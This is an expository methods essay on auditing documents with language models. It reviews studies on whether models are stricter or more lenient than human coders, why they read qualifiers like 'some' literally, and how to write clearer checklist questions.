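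The type of item affects how much reviewers and models disagree, but it doesn't reliably predict which is stricter. They usually disagree little on items about visible elements. In the STROBE study, both models agreed perfectly with every human reviewer on whether a paper stated its objectives and limitations. In the CONSORT comparison by Tsybulnik and colleagues, the three models agreed almost completely on scientific background and differed most on why the trial ended or was stopped.

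That last item shows how a scoring rule can make a model look strict. Tsybulnik and colleagues gave zero to any item that a model called not applicable, while He and colleagues kept "not applicable" as a separate category. A model that answers "not applicable" when an article is silent would lose points under the first rule and miss a failure under the second. Some of the 26-point spread between the three models may therefore come from how often each gave that answer.

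A model that is lenient overall can still be strict on particular items. Kataoka and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on 120 rehabilitation reviews. Human reviewers had failed 92 of these for not explaining how they tabulated or displayed results, and Qwen3-Max passed all 92 on that item. But it failed 55 of the 91 reviews that the humans had passed on data availability. (These item labels come from the paper's tables, and its text labels some items differently.) A data availability statement is about as easy to see as any item, so the difference between visible elements and judgement can't explain this result.

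Models can also be more lenient than human reviewers, even when a question's wording is demanding. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 38 papers about post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated. The models used a 21-item checklist for research that sorts people into groups by how they change over time. One item asks whether a paper reports the size of each group "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models the researchers tried. The language models often answered yes when they found group sizes for one or more of these, whereas the human raters required group sizes for all of them. GPT-5, by contrast, had applied a stated condition strictly in the Saudi audit.

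Human reviewers also differ from each other. In the CHEERS study, the gap between GPT-4o and the reviewers was 1.2 or 4.2 items per paper, depending on whose rating was used when the two reviewers disagreed. The STROBE results suggest that a model could seem stricter than a junior reviewer but about as strict as a senior one.

Prompts often push models toward the strictness or leniency that a study then reports. He and colleagues asked for a list of only the non-compliant and not-applicable items, so any item that a model overlooked counted as compliant. Bilgin and colleagues told their models not to infer missing details, and acknowledge that this probably made the scoring more conservative. Dun and colleagues turned each CHEERS item into a yes/no question, some with several conditions, and did not tell GPT-4o to look at supplementary files. Any of these choices could have affected the results,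 but none of the three studies tested the effect of its own choices.

Marino and colleagues compared a standard prompt, which asked GPT-4o for scores that were "rigorous but fair", with a version that asked it to be "harsh but fair". The harsh version cut its average overestimate from 0.458 to 0.125 points. But the average size of its errors, ignoring direction, rose from 0.558 to 0.642, and weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. The errors presumably grew because the harsh prompt also lowered scores that had been right or already too low.

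The same model can also look lenient on one set of documents and strict on another. Across the 120 rehabilitation reviews, Qwen3-Max wrongly failed 4.9% of the items that the reviewers had passed and wrongly passed 50.7% of those they had failed. Overall, the model passed about 79% of items and the reviewers passed about 63%. If the two error rates stayed the same on better-reported articles, the model would look slightly strict once reviewers passed more than about 91% of items, because wrong fails would then outnumber wrong passes. Forero and colleagues likewise found that the chatbots overestimated most on the reviews with the lowest expert scores.

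Whether a model is stricter or more lenient than human reviewers matters when an auditor applies it to documents that no person has coded. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, checked a model on 50 trials and then ran it on 21,041. They found that CONSORT compliance rose from 27% before 1990 to 57% after 2010. A model with constant error rates would understate a rise like this, because the older trials contain more failures for it to miss.

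### Measuring the direction on a sample

An auditor can check whether a model is stricter or more lenient than people by having people code a random sample of the documents in the audit. Unlike in the CHEERS study, the coders should not see the model's answers before giving their own. The auditor should decide in advance how to score "partly" and "not applicable", and apply the same rule to the model's answers and the coders'. The model should get the same prompt and files as in the full audit.

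The simplest measure is the bias index with its sign kept, meaning the model's pass rate minus the humans'. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a model and human raters both marked answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Model: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model accepted 62.1% of the answers and the humans accepted 72.0%, so the leaning is −9.9 percentage points, meaning the model was stricter. The mix of documents affects this overall figure, so it helps to calculate each error rate separately as well. The model rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted (10.8 out of 72.0) and accepted 3% of those they rejected (0.9 out of 28.0).

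For a long checklist, the auditor should calculate the leaning document by document, because answers about the same document are not independent. Forero and colleagues used the Bland-Altman method, which subtracts the human score from the model's score for each document. The mean of these differences is the leaning, and about 95% of documents should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of it if the differences are roughly normally distributed. For ChatGPT on PRIOR, the mean was +6.1 points and the range was −10.3 to +22.5. The model was more lenient than humans on average but could be stricter on an individual article.

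Forero and colleagues reported no significant difference between ChatGPT and the experts on PRIOR, but their test appears to have compared the group averages without pairing the two scores for each article. The mean paired difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points, which suggests a real but modest leniency. Of the four chatbots, ChatGPT had the average closest to the experts' on PRIOR but the lowest item-by-item accuracy (67.9%), so many of its errors must have cancelled out.

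The auditor should then repeat the count for each item, since opposite leanings on two items can cancel in the total. Each document contributes only one answer to an item, so a simple sign test works. If the model had no leaning, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Among 20 disagreements, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and one of 14 to 6 or wider about 12%. An item with five disagreements can't pass the usual 5% threshold even if all five go the same way. With a long checklist, a few items will cross that threshold by chance, so a surprising result is worth checking on new documents.

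A second reviewer should independently code at least part of the sample. If one reviewer passes 70% of items and the other 60%, a model that passes 65% is stricter than the first and more lenient than the second. The auditor would then need to settle what the items require before calling the model strict or lenient.

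## Why models take the wording literally

When GPT-5 failed privacy policies for not promising a copy "in a readable and clear format", it applied a condition that the coders had agreed to overlook. Models don't always do this, as the lenient results on reporting checklists show, but they do it often enough that an auditor will want to know why. The remedy depends on the cause, and there are three main candidates:

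| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Before answering, the model checks what the words strictly require | The same model becomes more literal when it thinks for longer |
| Missing context | The model has only the written question, while people know its purpose and the conventions around it | The model moves towards the coders when it gets their conventions, and people who lack them answer more like the model |
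| Training | Developers have trained recent models to follow instructions exactly | Later models, and later stages of a model's training, are more literal even with thinking off |

All three can be true at once, and they can overlap, since a model may learn during training how to spend its thinking.

### How well models pick up implied meaning

Comparisons with people show that models understand some implied meaning, though the results vary a lot with the type of implicature. A complete failure to understand implied meaning therefore can't explain why models take wording literally.

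In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 remarks that each imply a statement. They asked 90 people to rate how likely the implied statements were, and asked models whether they were true or false.

| Type of remark | Items | People | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
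| Newspaper text with an implied cause | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Short exchanges written for research | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Every other model in the main comparison did worse than guessing on the real conversations. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf near home. The gap between people and models is only approximate, because the two were scored differently. The researchers counted people as recognising an implicature when their ratings were above their own average, and a model when it favoured "true" over "false".

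The perfect score on "some" is also weak evidence that the models inferred what the speaker implied. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the remark and its context and asked only about the implied statement, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" item right. The models may have found statements of the form "not all places do this" plausible regardless of the remark.

The question format also affects how literally models take a word. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested six small, older models on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent". The models were generally much more likely to take "good" to imply "not excellent" when they chose between two readings than when they judged one reading at a time. In the two-way choice, some of them made this kind of inference almost every time. People are more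 selective. They readily infer "not all" from "some", but less often infer "not hot" from "warm". A model can therefore differ from people by making too many of these inferences as well as too few.

Larger models seem to understand indirect requests better. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that larger models came closer to matching people at working out what a user wants from a remark such as "I don't know how to start this assignment".

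### Thinking and the meaning of "some" and "or"

The best evidence on thinking comes from an experiment that compared models with themselves. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, kept each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and changed only how much it thought. For the models they studied most closely, the procedure was as follows:

1. They told the model that a speaker had said, for example, "Some boys play", and asked if it would infer that, in the speaker's view, not all of them do. A yes is the everyday reading. A no is the literal one, since the sentence is still true if every boy plays.
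2. They had the same model answer with thinking off, with thinking stopped after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and with thinking left to finish by itself.
3. They took the model's finished reasoning, cut it off at successive points, and made the model answer from the part before the cut.

If the model gives the everyday reading less often after thinking, the change can't come from different training or a different question. In 30 of 40 open models (ones whose weights anyone can download), thinking made "some", "or" or both significantly more literal. For "or", the everyday reading is "one or the other but not both". The table shows the change in the share of everyday readings, in percentage points:

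| Model | "Some", yes/no question | "Or", yes/no question | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

(For GPT-5, which always thinks, the comparison is between minimal and high effort. The changes of +1.9 and +10.6 are not statistically significant.)

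The yes/no results for the two Qwen models rest on only 26 to 33 items per word, but the effect also appeared in larger sets of 300 items. In those sets, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 38.8% of the time with thinking off and about 1% of the time after full thinking. So the model already favored the literal reading without thinking, and thinking removed most of the remaining everyday readings.

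### Why a little thinking has the opposite effect

Brief thinking made Qwen3-8B less literal, but the effect reversed when it thought for longer. When Kou and colleagues stopped the thinking after 128 tokens, the everyday reading of "some" was 37.2 points more common than with no thinking. After 512 tokens the increase was 5.1 points, and after 1,024 the everyday reading was 21.8 points less common than with no thinking.

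Cutting off finished reasoning at different points produced the same rise and fall. The share of answers that took the everyday reading rose from 35.8% with none of the reasoning to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% at the end. In about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts, the answer was the everyday reading at some early point and the literal one at the end.

Kou and colleagues propose that the model starts from what a speaker would ordinarily mean and later checks whether that strictly follows from the words. The everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all" always fails this check, because "some" never logically excludes "all". An answer taken early therefore reflects the everyday reading, while one taken after the check reflects the literal reading.

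One published reasoning text gives an example of such a check. Qwen was asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that the sentence is true, because "some" means at least one, but may not be the most precise description. It then read the question just as strictly, reasoning that the description only had to be good, not the best.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter as well as its length. In a preliminary test, Kou and colleagues began the reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then gave the everyday reading of "some" 44.9% of the time, up from 1.3% with ordinary reasoning. An opening sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised the share only to 11.5%, and one about what the words strictly entail raised it only to 5.1%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence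 about intent raised the share from zero to 12.8%.

Other findings fit the explanation less well. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but not the early rise. Kou and colleagues had expected phrases such as "technically" or "strictly speaking" to mark the point where the reading changes, but these came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B texts where it occurred. The phrases were at least as common in texts where the reading stayed the same. Cutting off a model's reasoning shows what it would answer from that point, which may differ from its interpretation at the time.

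People seem to respond to time pressure differently than models do. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which adults who had to answer quickly, or while remembering something else, were more willing to take "Some elephants are mammals" literally and accept it. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. Limiting a model's thinking doesn't make it answer like a hurried person.

### Exceptions, and what thinking improves

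Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 interpret "some" less literally, by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version. But Kou and colleagues tested both versions only with yes/no questions, where a tendency to answer yes can look like a less literal reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also appeared to become less literal with thinking, but much of the change was a growing tendency to answer yes. With thinking, it said yes more often even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and it gave the everyday reading less often when they reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer.

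The three-option question avoids this problem by asking whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false if the first is true. On this version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more literal with thinking, as did 21 of the 24 open models tested. But this version is close to a logic exercise, so it is hard to call a literal answer wrong. Neither format cleanly measures how a model would understand "some" in ordinary use.

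Thinking also improved other kinds of interpretation. Someone asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" might reply "I wore gloves", meaning no. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers like this and by 10.7 points on figurative language. None of the 14 models tested became significantly worse on the indirect answers. The difference between these results and those for sentences like "Some boys play" makes sense if thinking is a search for what follows from the words and the situation. "Some boys play" is complete when taken literally, but "I wore gloves" doesn't answer the question until the listener makes an inference.

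Thinking can also help a model revise its interpretation when a later remark cancels an implied meaning. Kou and colleagues reran the collection by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, which pairs each remark with a follow-up that takes back what the remark implied. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's recognition of the "some" implicatures fell from 100% to 65.2%, but the rate at which it adjusted to the follow-up rose from 46.4% to 94.2%. Turning thinking off to avoid literal readings would lose gains like these.

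Not all of the results matched Kou and colleagues' predictions. Before the main runs, they set a test that combined "some" and "or" with modals (words like "can" and "must"), and Qwen3-14B showed no overall change on it. The effect is reliable for "some" and "or" but not for every logical word.

People usually read "some" as "some but not all", which adds a condition that the wording leaves out. On the audit's copy question, the coders instead dropped a condition that the wording included, while GPT-5 kept it. A habit of checking the exact wording could explain both kinds of literal reading, but Kou and colleagues did not test whether longer thinking makes a model keep to a stated qualifier.

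Their finding applies more directly when a document uses these words. Suppose a policy states that the company shares some data with advertisers, and a checklist asks whether the policy indicates that other data stay private. A model that thinks for longer would probably be less likely to answer yes.

### Missing context

The clearest argument that models take wording literally because they lack context is that people also make mistakes without it. Independent coders who had only the published codebook for European summit statements reached much lower agreement than the team that wrote it.

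*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers evidence from a much wider range of tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch gave models 5,003 pairs, each made up of a text and one criterion from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. The pairs came from collections that people had already rated, including school essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Three of the five main judges were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All five read the same criteria, with no examples of how the human raters had applied them.

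On all seven collections with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On six of the seven, Jev and the three language models also gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. Written reasoning isn't necessary for this strictness, since Jev showed it without reasoning in writing before answering. Asking the language models for more reasoning effort didn't change the overall pattern either.

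The essays show how a missing convention could cause such a lean. Trained raters had scored essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. On the five-level grammar scale, the middle level reads "Some errors in grammar and usage" and the top level is described as "native-like facility". A rater who has seen hundreds of learner essays knows how many errors count as "some" for this group, which the wording doesn't specify. Jev and the language models marked grammar one to two levels too low on average. They matched the human level at most 19% of the time, while individual raters matched each other about half the time.

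The models did much better on cohesion, where the levels are defined by things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. They matched the human level 36% to 45% of the time, compared with 45% for individual raters. Similarly, in a collection of chatbot replies, the models agreed best with people on how much detail a reply contained, and much less on qualities such as correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that models come closest to raters when a criterion describes something visible in the text, and do worse when its meaning depends on knowing the population or the raters' habits.

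Raising every mark the models gave on every essay criterion by one level increased their exact agreement from 13–30% to 47–60%, about as good as the raters' 51%. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the results. Still, the models mostly seem to have applied a harsher standard, because a single adjustment could not have helped so much if they had been unable to tell better essays from worse ones.

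In another comparison, two collections of chatbot dialogue used the same wording to define an engaging reply. Raters gave the top mark 59% of the time in the first collection and 35% in the second. Jev and the language models gave much lower scores than the raters in the first collection but similar scores in the second. Either the raters judged replies relative to the others they saw, or the collections differed in some way that the models' scores did not reflect.

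A gap of this kind can also come from raters overlooking an error, rather than from a legitimate convention. On a scale for factual accuracy, raters gave the top level, "entirely accurate", to 50 of 120 answers, including at least two that contained mistakes. One included the false claim that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. All the judges marked that answer down, and the language models identified the error. The raters may have read "entirely" loosely, or they may have missed the mistake. Supplying context would help only in the first case.

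Literal reading could also make the models more lenient. Under one criterion, judges had to decide only whether a reply was understandable, not whether it was otherwise well formed. Human raters still tended to fail replies that contradicted themselves, while the models usually passed them.

The Decider's result is the strongest evidence that missing context is not the full explanation. Given the same essay criteria, also without examples, it matched the raters' level 51.0% of the time in one of its two formats, almost exactly the raters' own rate. The Decider either already had what the other models lacked or did not need it, and nothing its developers have disclosed about its training data explains the result.

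Models also don't always use the context they have. In scenarios by Kou and colleagues, the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. "Some" is misleading if the speaker knows the answer is "all", but fine if they haven't checked everything. A panel of annotators made this distinction in every scenario they judged. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between the two situations. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 84.0 points at low effort and fell to 62.5 at high effort.

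Rao and Callison-Burch write that their data cannot separate literal reading from unstated conventions, shared training or a general tendency to avoid top marks. They identified the possible conventions from the models' errors and did not run an experiment that gave the models those conventions. In a different setting, Hota and Jokinen found that users rated chatbot answers as more relevant when the prompt spelled out what the user was implying. This shows that context can help, but users' ratings don't measure whether a model's codes match a coder's.

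### Training to follow instructions exactly

Developers have said that they trained some models to take instructions more literally. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for software developers, says the model was trained to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier ones, which guessed more freely at what a user meant. Anthropic writes that it trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that users who want a model to go beyond the request may have to ask for that. Its documentation for the later Claude Opus 4.8 lists literal instruction following among the topics that prompt writers should know about.

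Training models to follow instructions literally makes sense because a developer who asks for a list of five items in a fixed format wants exactly that, and a model that guesses at deeper intentions is hard to build on. An audit item reaches the model as part of its instructions, so the same training could lead it to treat each qualifier as a requirement. This is an inference, because obeying "return only yes or no" differs from deciding how strictly to apply "in a readable and clear format" to someone else's document.

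For models trained to follow instructions precisely, both companies also advise users to supply context, such as the purpose of a request. Anthropic recommends explaining why a requested behaviour matters. In its later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, OpenAI suggests describing the desired outcome and warns that detailed instructions written for older models can produce "overly mechanical answers".

The results on reporting checklists fit the training explanation in one respect. GPT-4o, which predates this change at OpenAI, judged far more items as met than GPT-5 did on the same emergency medicine reviews. But GPT-4o was stricter than human reviewers on health economics papers, and GPT-5 differs from it in many ways besides how literally it follows instructions, including its use of thinking.

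Better evidence comes from models whose developers publish copies saved at different stages of training. Kou and colleagues tested such copies with thinking off, recording how often each gave the everyday reading of "some":

| Model family | Stage | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Base model, before instruction training | 75.6% |
| | After imitating examples of reasoning | 39.7% |
| | After learning from preferred answers | 53.8% |
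| | After reinforcement learning (final) | 32.1% |
| Tülu-3 | After imitating example answers | 46.2% |
| | After learning from preferred answers | 14.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 14.1% |

In both model families, the finished model was much more literal than the earliest version tested, even with thinking off. The main drop in everyday readings came at a different training stage in each family, so no single kind of training is responsible. But a version of Qwen trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek's R1 became less literal, giving the everyday reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the Qwen model it started from.

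Another result in the same experiment counts against the simplest form of the training explanation. Developers had also applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo-3 base model, using different kinds of tasks for different versions. The version trained on instruction following gave the everyday reading of "some" 89.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, so rewarding it for following instructions did not make it more literal about that word. Models might still learn literal habits from other kinds of instruction training, or apply them to qualifiers but not to "some".

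The effect of thinking also depends on the training stage. After OLMo-3 had learned from preferred answers, thinking lowered the everyday reading by a further 32.1 points. After the final stage, thinking lowered it by only 2.6 points, since the model was already fairly literal without thinking. Turning thinking off would do little to restore the everyday reading in a model like this, so an auditor who tries it and sees no change can't conclude that the model's literalness comes from the question.

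### Tracing an audit disagreement to its cause

No study found so far traces an audit disagreement to any one of these causes. The 31 copy-question cases in the Saudi audit are consistent with all of them. GPT-5 becomes more literal about "some" with more reasoning, it had not received the coders' rule about the missing format, and its developer had already trained an earlier model to follow wording closely.

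The evidence for missing context is the easiest to connect to that audit, because the researchers recorded a specific rule that the coders had and GPT-5 lacked. The effect of thinking is better established in general because of the controlled comparison, but only for a few words, and the audit question didn't depend on them. Training clearly changes how literally a model takes wording, but the role of instruction following is still uncertain.

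Adding reasoning effort to the test suggested earlier for the Saudi audit could narrow down the cause. The auditor would run the copy question at minimal and at high effort, each with and without the coders' rules. If thinking is the main cause, GPT-5 should pass more of the policies that lack a stated format at minimal effort than at high effort, even without the rules. If missing context is the main cause, adding the rules should change its answers at both effort levels, and by more than changing the effort does. A model that thinks less may also overlook passages in a long policy, so the auditor should have it quote the sentence it relied on and compare only answers based on the same sentence.

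Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving untrained readers the same texts that their models received. In the Saudi case, these readers would see the policy and the question but not the coders' decisions. If many of them also answered no, the strict reading would come more from the question than from the model. If nearly all answered yes, GPT-5 would be missing something that ordinary readers have, and thinking or training would become more likely causes.

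Training is the hardest cause for an auditor to test, because OpenAI doesn't publish versions of GPT-5 from different stages of training. Researchers could instead give the copy question, with and without its qualifier, to versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages. The answers would show whether, and at which stage, OLMo-3 starts to take the qualifier literally, although GPT-5's training may have gone differently.

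## Writing audit questions with qualifiers, compound conditions and negation

More than half of all disagreements in the Saudi audit came from the question about copies of data, at least partly because its wording required more than the coders intended. Auditors can't change how OpenAI trained GPT-5, but they can make clear what a question requires before anyone answers it.

The nearest thing to a direct test of rewriting comes from van der Kuil and colleagues, whose models rated the papers about post-traumatic stress. On the worst item of the original checklist, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Guessing would usually do better than that on a yes/no item, so the models were probably applying a different rule. The researchers then revised the checklist on four principles:

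- replace vague terms with things a reader can observe in the text
- split items that ask two questions at once
- remove "if so, then" items that depend on an earlier answer
- ask only for information that papers can reasonably be expected to contain

Agreement was higher on the revised checklist, both as a raw percentage and after correction for chance. This supports rewriting in general, but it can't show which of the four principles helped. The models answered both versions only for the post-traumatic stress papers, and their disagreements with the experts on those papers had guided the revision. The experts did not answer the new items, so the researchers matched each one to an old item and reused the experts' original answers. The system also used each item to search the paper for the ten most relevant passages, so rewording an item could change which passages a model read as well as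 how it understood the item.

### Deciding what each qualifier is for

A qualifier may be a condition for answering yes, a detail to record separately, or legal phrasing that the writer copied without meaning anything by it. To find out which, the writer can imagine a document that meets every part of the question except the qualifier. If the document should fail, the qualifier is a condition. If it should pass but readers of the audit would want to know about the gap, the qualifier is a detail to record separately. If it should pass and nobody would want to know, the writer can delete the qualifier.

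Alashwali and Alhuzali left one such detail, how quickly a company would respond to a request, out of their four main questions. The coders recorded it in a second, more detailed pass, which GPT-5 did not repeat. Among policies that declared a right to destruction or a copy, or a way to complain, more than 80% gave no time frame for a response. If the main questions had included "within a stated time", a literal reader would have failed most of the policies that the coders passed. The coders also treated the format of the copy as a detail, but the phrase about format stayed in the main question.

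When a qualifier is a condition for answering yes, the item should say so. Language models often marked the checklist item on group sizes as met when a paper gave only partial figures. An instruction such as "Answer yes only if the paper gives group sizes for every model it tested" would make the condition harder to overlook.

The wording of a condition should also be something a reader can check. "Readable and clear" leaves open whether a spreadsheet counts. The writer could instead accept any policy that names a common file format or describes the copy as readable, clear or usable.

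Some indirect evidence supports being specific. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers graded the question by how many answers were wrong. After adjusting for the other features measured, questions that were not specific had 2.4 times the odds of a worse grade, and those with complex clauses had 1.8 times. These are correlations, and they concern wrong answers to questions with known answers, whereas an auditor's problem is often that a question has two defensible readings.

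### Three ways to rewrite the copy question

Suppose a policy says: "You can ask us for a copy of the personal data we hold about you by writing to customer support." It does not mention a format. The table shows the answer that each version of the question would support:

| Version | Question | Answer for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in substance | Does the policy tell users that they can request a copy of their personal data in a readable and clear format? | No on a literal reading, yes by the coders' rule |
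| Qualifier removed | Does the policy tell users that they can request a copy of their personal data? | Yes |
| Split into two questions | (a) Does the policy tell users that they can request a copy of their personal data? (b) What does the policy say about the format of a copy: readable, clear or similar; another description; or nothing? | (a) Yes (b) Nothing |
| Qualifier declared non-essential | The original question, followed by: "Answer yes if the policy offers a copy, even if it does not mention the format." | Yes |

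This is an illustration. Alashwali and Alhuzali did not test any of the rewrites, and GPT-5 might not answer as the wording suggests.

Removing the qualifier is the simplest option, and it suits an audit that only checks whether policies tell users they can get a copy, but it leaves the auditor with no information about formats. Splitting the question requires one more answer per policy, but the auditor could then report how many policies offer a copy and how many of those describe its format. A reader who thinks the law requires the format can then apply the stricter standard without repeating the audit.

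A note declaring the qualifier non-essential makes sense when the original wording has to stay, for instance because an earlier audit used it. But the note conflicts with the question, which still includes the qualifier. Tai and Li found a similar conflict in the codebook entry for assassination, and their model overused that label. Auditors should therefore state in the note that it takes priority over the question.

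None of these versions makes clear how to answer when a policy offers only "access" to personal data, so that case needs its own answer option.

### Splitting compound questions

A compound question, which survey researchers call double-barreled, asks about two or more things but allows only one answer. Its effect on a total depends partly on whether "or" or "and" joins the parts.

A well-known survey question asks Americans whether they are an evangelical or born-again Christian. *Born Again but Not Evangelical?* (2022) describes a survey experiment on this question. More than a third of the White Americans who count as evangelical under this question reject that label, as do just under two thirds of the African Americans. They may have been accurate in answering yes, since either part is enough, but researchers are wrong to treat that yes as an answer about one part. If a question joins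 its parts with "and", a no doesn't show which part is missing.

People may also answer one part of a compound question and disregard the other. Menold (2020) draws this conclusion in *Double Barreled Questions* from two randomized experiments, in which average answers to two-part questions differed from average answers to versions that kept only one part. If a coder considers only one part of an "and" question while a model requires both, the model will look too strict.

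Errors can accumulate when a question is split into parts. If a model answers each of three parts correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right for about 86% of documents. An auditor who needs a single verdict should decide in advance how the parts combine, and calculate the verdict from the separate answers.

Whether splitting helps also depends on what is split. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways for models to judge how well a reference text supported an answer. One checked each claim in the answer separately, and the other judged the answer as a whole, using equally detailed instructions. The whole-answer method was more accurate with every model on two of the three datasets, where the correct label depended on whether the answer was complete. This makes sense, because an incomplete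 answer can consist entirely of well-supported claims. Checking claim by claim did slightly better on a set of 60 answers with looser labels.

To check a privacy policy for missing information, it is safer to split the legal requirement into parts and look for each part in the policy. If an auditor instead splits the policy into statements and checks each against the law, a policy that never mentions copies could pass, because it has no statement about them to check.

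### Keeping exceptions

Many rules state a duty and then limit it, and the limit is easy to lose when someone turns the rule into a test item. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found this in a system that tests whether AI models follow a rulebook. The system extracts each rule, restates it in a standard form and writes four prompts to test it. A judge model then labels each reply as compliant or not. The researchers extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, including financial regulations and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models.

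A domain expert compared 56 of the restated rules with the original passages and judged 53 of them (94.6%) faithful. But the expert's notes show that several of the rules judged faithful had lost a limiting clause. One kept a prohibition but dropped the exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. Another covered how a model should handle instructions from other AI agents, but left out that the model need not follow them and should use context to decide. If a model correctly relies on the missing clause, the judge may count its reply as a violation.

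Rhodes and Singer conclude that their method overstates violations and never understates them. They did not measure by how much, so it is unclear how far the overstatement contributes to results such as GPT-4o breaking 70.7% of the strictest rules in OpenAI's specification at least once. The overstatement may be small, because the judge saw the original passage next to the shortened rule and could sometimes have noticed the exemption.

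Their conclusion about direction applies to lost exemptions. An item that loses a requirement, such as "in a readable and clear format", is easier to pass and so may understate violations instead.

Suppose a law requires companies to delete personal data on request unless another law requires them to keep it. A policy that makes an exception for tax records would fail the item "Does the company delete all personal data on request?" The writer could add, "Answer yes if the company keeps only data that a law requires it to keep."

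A second person should compare each item with its source before the audit begins. Asking them "Which words in the source have no counterpart in the item?" would be better than asking "Is this item faithful?", which is too broad because the BMMS expert could call a rule faithful and still notice a missing clause.

The first round of the BMMS check used a compound question, which covered both whether a passage was an obligation and whether the restated rule matched it. In the second round, Rhodes and Singer asked separately whether the passage was an obligation, whether the restated rule matched it, and whether the passage applied to an AI system. Separating the questions proved useful, since four of the 15 passages that the expert classed as obligations did not apply to an AI system, while five of the ten classed as descriptions did.

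### Choosing the form of the question

The same content can appear as a yes/no question, a statement to agree with or a choice between options. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 scenarios about insurance claims to test how much the choice of format affects models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal text. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to a car and to accessories in or on it, and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS. The question is whether ordinary English speakers would consider the GPS covered.

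Fifteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, answered every scenario in nine forms. For each model and scenario, the researchers took the judgement that most of the nine forms produced and counted how often each form produced the opposite one:

| Form | Question, in short | Opposite judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | 24% |
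| Options, "not covered" first | A. Not covered. B. Covered. | 24% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options, "covered" first | A. Covered. B. Not covered. | 39% |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

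(The percentages come from dividing the published counts by the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.)

A model gave the same judgement in all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. This figure exaggerates the problem for an auditor, since many of the models were small or had not been trained to follow instructions. On the plain yes/no form, six of them gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and a model that always gives the same answer will give contradictory judgements when the question is reversed.

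GPT-4 was steadier, giving its own majority judgement 82% of the time. Even without the four most disruptive forms, it gave the same judgement in all five remaining forms for only 92 scenarios (67%), which is low for a tool meant to measure the meaning of a text.

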